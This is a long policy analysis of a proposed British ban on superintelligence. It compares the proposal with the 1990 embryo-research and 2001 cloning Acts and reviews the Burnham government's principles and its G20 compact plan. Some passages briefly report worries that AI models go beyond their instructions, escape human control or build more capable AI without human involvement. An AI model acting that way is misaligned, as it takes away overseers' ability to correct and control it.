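Hassabis accepts much of the argument for caution. In 2023 he and his co-founder Shane Legg signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. The next month he told the BBC at the AI summit in Delhi that the industry needed "smart regulation" of the real risks.

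All of this fits better with an international agreement than with a ban in one country. A pause that everyone joined would not change DeepMind's position relative to its competitors, whereas a British ban would restrict DeepMind and leave OpenAI free to carry on in San Francisco. Ministers could quote Hassabis when opposing Sobel's bill, and Sobel could quote him when asking them to pursue a treaty.

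Hassabis also no longer runs the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu shares some of his concern, and told the Financial Times that the risk of losing control is the reason to keep humans involved in self-improvement. But he said in the same interview that "being at the frontier is priority zero", and that DeepMind's guiding ambition was still artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. He seems to intend to manage the danger while moving as fast as his rivals.

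Some British politicians already doubt that the company will do this reliably without a law. In August 2025, 60 of them signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. A much milder law than Sobel's could settle this dispute, which was about when a document should be published.

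### Whether foreign ownership makes a ban easier

There is a reasonable case that Britain could bear the loss of DeepMind's most advanced work. Google bought the company in 2014, and its parent, Alphabet, owns the technology and keeps the profits. The British company's £57 million tax charge is tiny relative to the public finances, though its well-paid staff probably contribute a good deal more in income tax. Senior researchers are already leaving, and Google has already moved control of Gemini to California. A ban would also spare much of what DeepMind does, including the scientific research for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize.

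But ministers may see DeepMind as the one AI company they must not drive away. It is the main reason London has other laboratories. Silver, Graepel and most of Ineffable's new co-founders learned their trade there, and Kahn describes the same pattern across a generation of start-ups. If Google moved 1,000 researchers abroad, Britain would lose their salaries and the companies they might later have founded. OpenAI and Anthropic came to London partly to recruit such people and would have less reason to expand there.

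Ministers are likely to find the second view more persuasive. The harm would be visible, quick and associated with a famous company, whereas the benefit would be a small reduction in a risk that other countries largely control. Google wouldn't need to lobby hard, since ministers already worry about losing access to American models. The government has also tied its reputation to British AI through Ineffable, which it could hardly describe as foreign.

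A narrower ban would disrupt the laboratories much less. If Parliament prohibited only superintelligence as the draft defines it, and left out precursor skills and automated research, DeepMind and OpenAI could continue all their current work in London. Ineffable could too, at least until it came close to building superintelligence. Ministers would then have little reason to fear that laboratories would relocate, but the law would lack the provisions that let the authorities act early.

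## Embryo research and cloning: two times Britain legislated early

Britain has at least once outlawed something before anyone could do it. In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, when scientists could keep one alive for only about a week. Some peers see that law as a model for superintelligence. In January 2026 Baroness Harding reminded the Lords that the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed the limit, had thought through the moral question before the technology arrived. Three days later, Lord Hunt took up the point in his debate on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). He added that Warnock's framework had given British embryology a competitive advantage, and that Britain could gain the same advantage by leading on superintelligence.

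Parliament acted early again in 2001, when it banned human reproductive cloning within three weeks of a court ruling. The Australian state of Victoria had already legislated on embryo research in 1984, and Germany had outlawed human cloning in 1990, so neither British law was the first of its kind.

### Why Warnock's committee chose the fourteenth day

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. IVF often leaves spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on them. Ministers set up Warnock's committee in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

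According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017), the committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Some people thought an embryo was a person from fertilisation, while others thought research should continue for as long as scientists could keep the embryo alive. Warnock looked for a limit that most people could accept rather than trying to work out who was right. The committee considered the fifth day, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes.

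Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, suggested the fourteenth day as the limit. At about that point, the primitive streak, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

The limit was therefore based on how an embryo develops and had little to do with the state of laboratory technique. Harding said that embryos could survive for only two days at the time, but that figure is too low. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, note that scientists had grown blastocysts, embryos about five days old, by 1971. Cavaliere puts the practical maximum before 2016 at about seven days. Harding was right that Warnock's limit left a margin beyond what was then possible, but the margin was closer to one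 week than two.

Warnock also wanted a rule that inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

### Enoch Powell's bill and the Brecon by-election

Most of the MPs and peers who debated Warnock's report that autumn opposed all embryo research. In December 1984 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a private member's bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos except to help a woman become pregnant. On 15 February 1985 the Commons gave it a second reading by 238 votes to 66, with support from Labour, Conservative, Liberal and Scottish National Party MPs. Margaret Thatcher's government was neutral, and The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that most of the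 Cabinet had abstained.

Powell's bill got through committee and reached its report stage on Friday 3 May. MPs began that day with a minor road traffic bill about time limits for producing documents. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 3 May 1985* (1985) lists about 20,000 words of debate on the time limits and 10,600 on Powell's bill, which ran out of time.

His supporters had one more chance. Andrew Bowden, a Conservative, had won a ballot to choose a motion for debate on Friday 7 June, and he proposed that the House sit until it finished the bill. But motions to call a by-election come first, so Bowden's had to wait when the Labour MP Dennis Skinner moved one for the Welsh seat of Brecon and Radnor. Skinner told the House that the timing was "purely a coincidence", according to Hansard (1985). He talked about unemployment, pensions and the candidates, and another MP said he had brought several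 books on the railway history of central Wales.

Bowden didn't get to speak until 2.15pm. The debate had to stop fifteen minutes later, which effectively ended the bill. Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative, tried to revive it in 1986 and complained that opponents wouldn't even allow a debate.

Powell's bill passed its second reading by a majority of 172 and the government was neutral, but a few determined opponents still blocked it. Sobel's bill has had no second reading and ministers oppose it, so its opponents wouldn't need delaying tactics like Skinner's.

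In the few minutes left on 7 June, the former Labour leader Michael Foot argued that the health department should consult doctors and then introduce its own bill (Hansard, 1985). Ministers eventually introduced one, but by then MPs wanted the opposite of what Powell had proposed.

### How embryo research survived

Powell's bill alarmed scientists into organising. The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which required applicants to explain why they couldn't use animals instead, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. Researchers also founded a campaign group, Progress, in November 1985. Theodosiou and Johnson describe how it came to focus on one benefit, testing embryos for inherited disease before placing them in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, 32% of respondents supported embryo research, but 51% did when the question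 mentioned eliminating genetic diseases.

The test didn't exist yet, and Powell demanded evidence that anyone was working on it. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure helped start the research. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancy after such a test.

The government's bill gave MPs a free vote on research. On 23 April 1990 they rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. Since Powell's second reading, the number voting against research had fallen only from 238 to 195, while the number voting for it had risen by 300, largely because more than 250 extra MPs took part. Powell's large majority came partly from low attendance on a Friday, and a Friday win for Sobel would be similarly weak evidence of what the whole House thought.

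The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed licensed research on human embryos for up to 14 days and made research beyond that limit a crime. It also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). *The embryo as moral work object* calls the HFEA crucial to the Act's passage because it gave the public a way to hold scientists to account.

More than a dozen countries now have the 14-day limit in law, by Cavaliere's count, and an American government panel endorsed it in 1994. No treaty required those countries to adopt it. Copying Britain restricted little research when nobody could yet keep an embryo alive for that long.

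### Nineteen days in 2001

The 1990 Act covered embryos "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had made Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. The government's lawyers thought a court would interpret the Act according to its purpose and apply it to cloned human embryos too. If so, anyone who wanted to clone a baby would need a licence from the HFEA, which would refuse.

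Labour promised a specific ban in its 2001 manifesto but left it out of that June's Queen's Speech. Hunt, then a health minister, later told peers that a manifesto promise lasts for a whole parliament and that there was "very great demand on the legislative timetable" (Hansard, 2001). Ministers have given a similar answer about the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024.

On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act meant what it said. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, had brought the case to challenge research on cloned embryos, and its victory left both the research and reproductive cloning unregulated. The government announced a bill the next day. The Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) gives the dates:

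| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November | High Court ruling |
| 21 November | Ministers introduce the bill in the Lords |
| 26 November | The Lords pass all its stages |
| 29 November | The Commons pass all its stages |
| 4 December | Royal Assent, and the Act comes into force |

Ministers were worried about Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had said he would go ahead with reproductive cloning. Hazel Blears, another health minister, told MPs that people from overseas had said they would come to Britain to do it, according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*. An announcement from the United States the day before the Lords debate suggested that the technique was advancing.

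Hardly anyone in Parliament wanted to allow cloned babies, so members argued about haste and research instead. MPs who wanted a different approach lost by 288 votes to 49, and the bill then passed its second reading without a vote.

It was also tiny, with only one offence, which is placing in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The maximum sentence is ten years. Hunt explained in Hansard (2001) that the bill avoided the word "cloning" because it meant different things to different people.

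The bill passed so quickly that MPs debated no amendments, and Baroness Knight, a Conservative peer, complained that it wouldn't stop anyone from implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 18 January 2002, so the gap would have closed after about two months even without the legislation.

### What the two Acts had that a superintelligence ban lacks

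| | 1990 Act | 2001 Act | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Government | Government | A backbencher, against ministers' wishes |
| Main prompt | A two-year expert inquiry | A sudden legal gap | Expert warnings and a campaign |
| Prohibited act | Keeping an embryo past 14 days | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | Building a system that could defeat the authorities |
| Regulator | The new HFEA | The existing HFEA | None yet |

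Government backing matters most. Powell and Hargreaves had the support of many MPs but failed to get their bills passed, while in 2001 ministers who had said the timetable was full found time to legislate within two weeks. If Burnham wanted a ban, a lack of parliamentary time wouldn't prevent it.

An inquiry would be easy to start. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords in January that their AI committee had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it. Lord Tarassenko, who thinks a moratorium would be unenforceable, backed Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. But Warnock's committee took two years to report, and Parliament took six more to legislate. At that pace, a commission that started in January 2027 would lead to an Act in 2035. AISI could save the commission some technical work, though in its November letter it didn't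 try to find a limit that the public would accept.

A legal shock like the one in 2001 is harder to imagine for AI, because there is no AI law for a court to open a gap in. The nearest equivalent is Narayan's claim that copyright law and a shortage of data centres already amount to a ban. If a court held that training on copyrighted work was lawful, he would be in a position a little like Hunt's in November 2001, although ministers then had actually relied on the old law. Antinori's announced plans also helped persuade them to legislate, whereas the government bought shares in Ineffable after it announced that it would build superintelligence.

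Both Acts prohibit something an inspector can recognise. Even so, the 1990 definition of an embryo was challenged in court after 11 years, because it described how people made embryos at the time. It survived only because the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's literal reading. ControlAI's draft avoids that problem because it defines superintelligence by what it could do to the authorities. That definition should last longer, but a court would find it much harder to apply than a limit it can check against a date in a laboratory notebook.

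AISI looks more like the Voluntary Licensing Authority than the HFEA, because it too began with the consent of the people it oversees. But AISI doesn't approve anything, whereas the Voluntary Licensing Authority issued licences, which got scientists used to asking permission before Parliament made it compulsory.

Warnock's system also mostly allowed research, within a limit, which is why Harding can admire it and still oppose an AI ban. It is a better precedent for licensing frontier AI with one firm prohibition than for a ban alone.

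### Money and foreign laboratories

There was money in biotechnology in 2001 too. David Amess, a Conservative MP, reminded the Commons that Tony Blair had predicted a European market worth $100 billion by 2005. But the Act prohibited only the cloning of babies, which hardly any company hoped to sell, and did not restrict the stem cell research that investors cared about. A superintelligence ban, by contrast, would stop some of the world's richest companies from pursuing their declared goal.

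Location is an even bigger difference. The HFEA could inspect British clinics, and people in Britain were no worse off if another country allowed longer experiments. In the 2001 debate Knight quoted Jacques Chirac, then president of France, as saying that "nothing will be resolved by banning certain practices in one country". That was an exaggeration for embryo research, but it would be close to the truth for superintelligence, because a system built in California could harm people in Britain as easily as one built in London.

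The Conservative peer Lord Markham objected in January that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. That is probably true, but an embryo in an incubator is easier to hide than a data centre, and British scientists still seem to have kept to the 14-day limit. They have little to gain by cheating because they need licences and grants and want to publish their results. A company that expected superintelligence to make it the most valuable in history would have a much stronger incentive to cheat.

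### Drawing a line without knowing where it belongs

Supporters of a ban can reply that Warnock didn't know where the right line was either. Three members of her committee refused to endorse its recommendations on research. Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since nobody could show that a 15-day-old embryo mattered more than a 13-day-old one. Parliament legislated without deciding when a person begins, so it could also legislate on superintelligence before there is an agreed definition of intelligence.

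This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for an agreed definition, but it wouldn't help a prosecutor much. People argued about where the limit on embryo research should be, but an embryologist with proper records knows which side of it an embryo is on. Experts could agree on a definition of superintelligence and still disagree about whether a particular model met it. Parliament could instead limit something measurable, such as the amount of compute used in training. But while embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1984, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute, so a compute limit would need constant revision.

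Parliament could shorten the 14-day limit later if it proved too generous, but if it set the limit for superintelligence too late, there might be nobody in a position to correct it. This difference favours the ban's supporters and is a reason to set the limit well short of the danger, as ControlAI's precursor rules try to do. But unlike Warnock's limit, those rules would interrupt work that people are already doing.

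Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever really a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that it restricted almost nobody at first, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could culture embryos that long. In 2016 a British team and an American team kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The HFEA recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, and on 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended 30 days.

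Smajdor is right about the pressure, but the British team in 2016 ended its experiment to comply with the law, and the limit hasn't changed in the ten years since. The prohibition didn't hinder researchers in 1990, and it was already in place by the time it did. A ban on superintelligence without the precursor rules could work in the same way, because London's laboratories could accept it today. Embryologists took 26 years to get close to their limit, which gave the HFEA plenty of time to establish itself, but AI companies may take far less time to approach theirs.

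## What Andy Burnham's government has said about a ban

Burnham hasn't asked Parliament to outlaw superintelligence. If he did, Parliament could probably pass a ban quickly, as it did for reproductive cloning. Between September and December 2026, he and his ministers began to speak much more gravely about advanced AI, but they didn't change their position on Sobel's bill.

### The reply to Sobel's bill

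The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan gave MPs his written statement on the summer's break-ins. He warned that AI could threaten public safety and national security if it advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. But he said existing security advice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and most of his remedies concerned security. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help it respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services strengthen their defences. Narayan didn't propose a law on how companies develop frontier AI.

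Narayan also told MPs that the risks cross borders and that "no country can address them alone". Ministers have repeated this argument ever since. It counts against a national ban even if superintelligence is as dangerous as Sobel thinks.

The government rejected the bill almost at once. According to Stan, it said that a ban was not the right approach. That is an objection to Sobel's method more than to his aim. Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted Burnham to set "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created".

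Ministers were vaguer about regulation in general. Liam Byrne wrote to Narayan about it on 16 September, apparently having heard that the minister had sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not. He enclosed an article he had written for the Times, which he said set out the government's approach, and told Byrne that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was probably just avoiding a commitment, because although the full range literally includes a ban, the government had turned one down about a fortnight earlier.

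### Whether Britain has already banned superintelligence

At Labour's conference a few days later, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. Breese reports that Narayan wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because he thought a lack of infrastructure and the copyright rules on training already amounted to a ban. If he were right, Sobel's bill would be unnecessary rather than misguided. His copyright argument covered only frontier language models based on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

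The argument about infrastructure is partly true for now. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey describes Britain as strong in AI research but with little frontier development of its own. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 specialised chips, whereas Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 at a single site in Memphis in 2024. Even so, the law firm DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* says that Cosine, a British company, is using Isambard-AI to develop what it calls the UK's first sovereign frontier model. A machine of that size is probably too small to train a frontier model, but the government is supporting Cosine's attempt.

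Ministers also intend to end the shortage. In July 2025 the government forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, and it wanted each AI growth zone to supply at least 500 megawatts. The first 100,000 chips in Memphis needed about 150 megawatts, so one finished growth zone could power a cluster three times as large. However, American companies have built much bigger sites since 2024, and many British data centres will run existing models rather than train new ones.

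Narayan is responsible for the growth zones, data infrastructure and public research computers, according to his official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. In June he called for more investment in data centres, as Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* reports. His job is therefore to end the shortage of data centres that might amount to a ban. The shortage also does not stop a laboratory in London from renting chips in Iowa.

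The copyright argument is weaker, partly because unlicensed training would probably lead to a civil claim rather than a prosecution. John Buyers of CMS told Breese that a developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. He thought the minister was describing how hard and expensive it is to license enough material. That is a serious commercial obstacle, but a rich company could pay to overcome it. British law also lets researchers copy works for computational analysis without permission, if they have lawful access and a non-commercial purpose.

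No British court has decided whether training a commercial model on unlicensed work infringes copyright. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that *Getty Images v Stability AI* was the closest the courts had come. Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability AI, a London company, had copied its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the training claim.

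Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, so Stability broke the law by bringing it into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model doesn't store the pictures, but Getty got permission to appeal. Unless a higher court disagrees, a British company can train its model abroad and sell it at home. *Permission to learn*, by the think tank Onward, explains that an international treaty, the Berne Convention, treats copyright as territorial, so British rules don't govern copying in other countries.

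Copyright may also be irrelevant to a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human writing, which is the kind Ineffable Intelligence intends to build. Ministers can't have thought of the copyright rules as the country's protection against superintelligence while they were proposing to relax them for AI companies.

### From "doomerism" to an age of superintelligence

Narayan's doubts about the danger explain his position better than copyright does. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026), Ahmed asked him about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction. Narayan replied that governments had to take such warnings seriously and that testing models was "clearly insufficient", but he was more worried about cyber attacks and AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons. He accepted that models sometimes go beyond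 their instructions, but thought the "logical loops" needed to make this an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

A few days later he complained that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", or excessive optimism, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A minister can reasonably spend most of his time on threats that have already arrived. But supporters of a ban can argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies a law, particularly if Narayan is right that Britain has no superintelligence industry to lose.

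Narayan's language changed within a fortnight. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", even though the UK has effectively banned the technology. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", almost the same words ministers used under Starmer, when they weren't planning a frontier AI law either.

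Narayan also compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and praised AISI as one. But the factory inspectors had powers under an Act of Parliament, including the right to enter mills, and AISI has no such powers. Parliament also acted without waiting for other countries to agree. His example therefore supports binding regulation better than it supports the voluntary system he was defending.

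The government's amendment of 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could lead to compulsory tests for some AI companies, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a more powerful model. According to Business Quarter, ministers responded on 20 November to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for an AI bill by stressing the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. The committee hadn't asked for a ban on superintelligence, so ministers' resistance to legislation extended well beyond Sobel's bill.

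### Burnham's four principles

Ten days later Burnham gave evidence for the first time to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) lists Sobel among the MPs present. The session came three days after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. Officials had taken services offline as a precaution, payments were continuing, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

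The attack made the hearing more urgent but did little to strengthen the case for a ban. As far as Burnham described it, people had used existing AI as a weapon, which better defences would help against. He was more concerned that AI might soon build more capable AI without human involvement, as AISI had warned him in its letter the day before. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and wanted to draw "a line in the sand". He said that humans had to remain in control of AI, and he set out four principles.

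| Principle | What Burnham asked for | Closest part of ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Control at every level | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | The ban on building systems that could defeat the authorities |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | The self-reporting scheme and protection for whistle-blowers |
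| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories | Inspectors' right to test any AI system |
| AI for good | Developers keep models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones | No direct equivalent |

Burnham's first principle, control, comes close to Sobel's position. If Sobel is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a company that builds one breaks this principle, because people couldn't be sure of stepping in when it went wrong. A government that applied the principle strictly would have to forbid companies to build a superintelligence until they knew how to control it.

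Burnham didn't draw that conclusion. He described the principles as the start of a conversation, and didn't say who would decide whether a system was under control or what would happen to a developer who lost control of one. A company could also accept the principle and carry on developing by promising to have adequate controls by the time it needed them, a defence that Sobel's bill wouldn't allow.

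The other principles are closer to the regulation that Byrne's committee had recommended two weeks earlier. Placing experts inside laboratories would go further than AISI's current arrangements, but it was only a possibility. When the Prime Minister's Office published its own list of the four principles that day, it left this out and said only that independent experts should be able to check developers' work.

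Burnham's principle of "AI for good" might be the hardest for other countries to accept, although it sounds the vaguest. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge, so the developer can't keep it away from bad actors. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more and more of these models. If China took the principle seriously, it would have to restrict one of its industry's main ways of winning customers.

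### Whether Burnham promised a law

Burnham didn't promise to legislate for a ban or introduce a frontier AI bill. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he put international principles first and gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which already gives ministers a way to add new requirements, doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

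His government made smaller commitments that day to pass the cyber bill and to amend it to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. This had more to do with the attack on the benefits system than with frontier AI. His new Cabinet committee on AI could prepare a law if he wanted one.

Business Quarter reports that Burnham acknowledged governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027 because the technology was moving so quickly. Barker similarly says that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically if his first four months in office are any guide. But safeguards need not include a ban, and Burnham gave no sign that he had one in mind.

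Ministers have sent mixed signals since. On 2 December Narayan told people to consider opening a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks. Narayan's worry about humans losing control of AI was a clear change in tone from September. But less than a week after Burnham made independent verification one of his principles, Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. The two positions are compatible if Burnham wants verification to remain voluntary until other countries agree to require it. Companies can already arrange voluntary verification with AISI.

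### How MPs and the laboratories responded

Byrne welcomed the principles at the hearing and said they echoed many of his committee's own, according to the transcript he published. But he doubted whether the companies would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his proposals had come partly from conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. Some people there had told him that "intervention is needed", because even they were becoming worried about the pace.

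That is useful support for a prime minister who fears losing access to American models, but it comes from Burnham's account of private conversations. He had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. A company can want governments to intervene and still oppose a particular rule, especially one that would make it publish its research or delay its next model. Nothing Burnham reported suggests that any of the companies asked for a ban.

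The prime minister accepted much of ControlAI and Sobel's description of the danger and offered a version of the international agreement they wanted, but he did not adopt their main remedy. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so the campaign doesn't depend entirely on his government.

The opposition parties aren't united behind a ban. The Liberal Democrats have mostly pressed ministers for the AI bill that Labour promised, and Conservatives range from Zac Goldsmith, who wants a ban, to Lord Young, who opposes any AI regulation. Burnham can therefore refuse Sobel without giving his opponents an obvious line of attack.

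### The plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham had been preparing his international plan since September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays a Politico report that he wanted to negotiate a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. The next day Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported his view that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. He told the United Nations that the frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk". At Labour's conference he promised to follow the presidency with a "new global code". By 30 November the plan had become a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes G20 leaders will agree in Manchester in November 2027.

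The G20's great advantage for this purpose is that the United States and China both belong to it, along with 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. But it decides by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles at Osaka in 2019, which included transparency and respect for human values, but companies had no duty to follow them and went on to build much more powerful systems.

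A Manchester Compact would have to be more specific to make a difference. AISI's proposed technical standards could help, since a government can check whether a laboratory has run an agreed test more easily than whether it respects human values. Burnham told MPs that King Charles has also been bringing people together to discuss the subject, and that a session at the palace would follow work at Ditchley Park, a country house used for diplomatic conferences. None of this amounts to the treaty that Sobel's bill would require ministers to seek.

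The United States is the biggest obstacle to a G20 compact on frontier AI. Ahmed reports that President Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling American laboratories would help China, and that the White House had reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Trump has not been entirely consistent, since he set up a process for vetting powerful models in June. Burnham seemed to be appealing to that willingness to vet models when he told the committee that AI lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". The G20 can adopt a text without the United States, as it did at Johannesburg in 2025, when the Americans boycotted the summit. But a compact wouldn't achieve much without the country that has most of the leading AI companies.

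### Agreement first or law first

Ministers have a good argument for starting with an international agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy research institute, points out that a few companies in the United States and China do most advanced AI development. If those two countries accepted limits, the danger would fall far more than if Britain banned work that hardly anyone does there. A British ban might also make Burnham less convincing as a neutral mediator, because American negotiators could say that he had taken a side by threatening their companies' staff with life imprisonment.

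But even if the G20 did agree to prohibit superintelligence, MPs would still need something like Sobel's bill, because in Britain a treaty doesn't create a criminal offence until Parliament passes an Act. Britain signed the treaty against anti-personnel mines in December 1997, for example, and Parliament passed the Landmines Act the following July so that the government could ratify it. If the G20 agreed only to a political compact, ministers would be free not to legislate.

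Sobel argued in PoliticsHome in July that Britain should act first and lead others towards a global ban. He also made a national security argument, telling the Commons that a truly sovereign country couldn't allow such a threat to be developed. That reason would apply even if no other country followed Britain's example. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek a treaty after the ban becomes law.

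The Climate Change Act 2008 is a fair test of how much a national law can influence other countries. It made Britain the first country to set itself a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions. Several countries later passed similar laws, but Britain's example couldn't make the largest polluters sign a binding treaty, and the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 ended without one. A ban on superintelligence might earn Britain less credit, because it would be giving up an industry that is mostly American, whereas the Act required it to cut its own emissions.

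Byrne's committee wants both domestic laws and an international convention, and warns that each has limitations on its own. This seems the most convincing position, because in three of his four principles Burnham asks other countries for things that British law doesn't require. Other governments could reasonably ask why Britain hasn't made its own developers do these things. Burnham could answer them without banning superintelligence, by passing the kind of regulation that Labour promised in 2024.
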